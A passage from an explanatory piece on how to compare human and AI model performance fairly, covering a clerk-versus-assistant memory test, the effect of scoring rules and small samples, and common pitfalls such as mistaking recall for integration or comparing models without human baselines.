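| Time | 40 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Cost | $1,200 | $60 | $150 |

The clerk and the assistant differ by at least ten points on every row except the first, but their averages are almost equal. The paired columns are more informative because they show that memory adds 85 points when somebody asks about an earlier case and only 10 when nobody does. This suggests that the assistant has stored the cases but seldom detects when they are relevant.

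The geometric mean puts the clerk far ahead because the assistant scored zero on one test. Suppose the tester gave both sides their notes back for the learning test, and the clerk then scored 70% and the assistant 65%. The geometric means would become 54% and 61%, putting the assistant ahead only because the rule about notes had changed.

Small samples also limit what such a table can show. With 40 tasks, the difference between 30% and 15% is only 6 tasks, 12 against 6, which could easily be chance. A tester would need to run more tasks before claiming that the clerk makes more connections unprompted, and would need to test many clerks, since people differ a great deal.

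### Where comparisons go wrong

A general-knowledge score mostly reflects what a person or model has read. Comparing one person with a model trained on the writing of millions is fair if the question is which would be more help with an unfamiliar disease, but people often mistake the model's wider knowledge for evidence of a broader mind. To find out how well each uses experience, the tester has to measure what each gains from the same new material.

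The opposite mistake is to compare one model with the best person in every field. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by using a single well-educated adult as their standard, not the combined knowledge of all such adults. Todd prefers a tougher standard for work because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. Either standard can be sensible, but a model that is worse at contract law than a specialist may still have more breadth.

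People also make the mistake of testing recall and then claiming integration. Being able to describe any of ten old cases on request doesn't show that a model or a doctor can weigh them against one another. High scores on long-context and cross-session tests often lead to this mistake, because most of the questions point to the facts needed to answer them.

Comparisons often test the model but not people. Writers describe how rich and connected human thinking feels, then compare that description with the model's benchmark scores. But a doctor who feels that her whole career informed a diagnosis can't tell from that feeling how many cases affected it. People also don't always use relevant knowledge they have, since most of the students who had just memorised the story of the general failed to apply it to the tumour problem. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't conclude from a model's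 low score that it has less breadth than a person.
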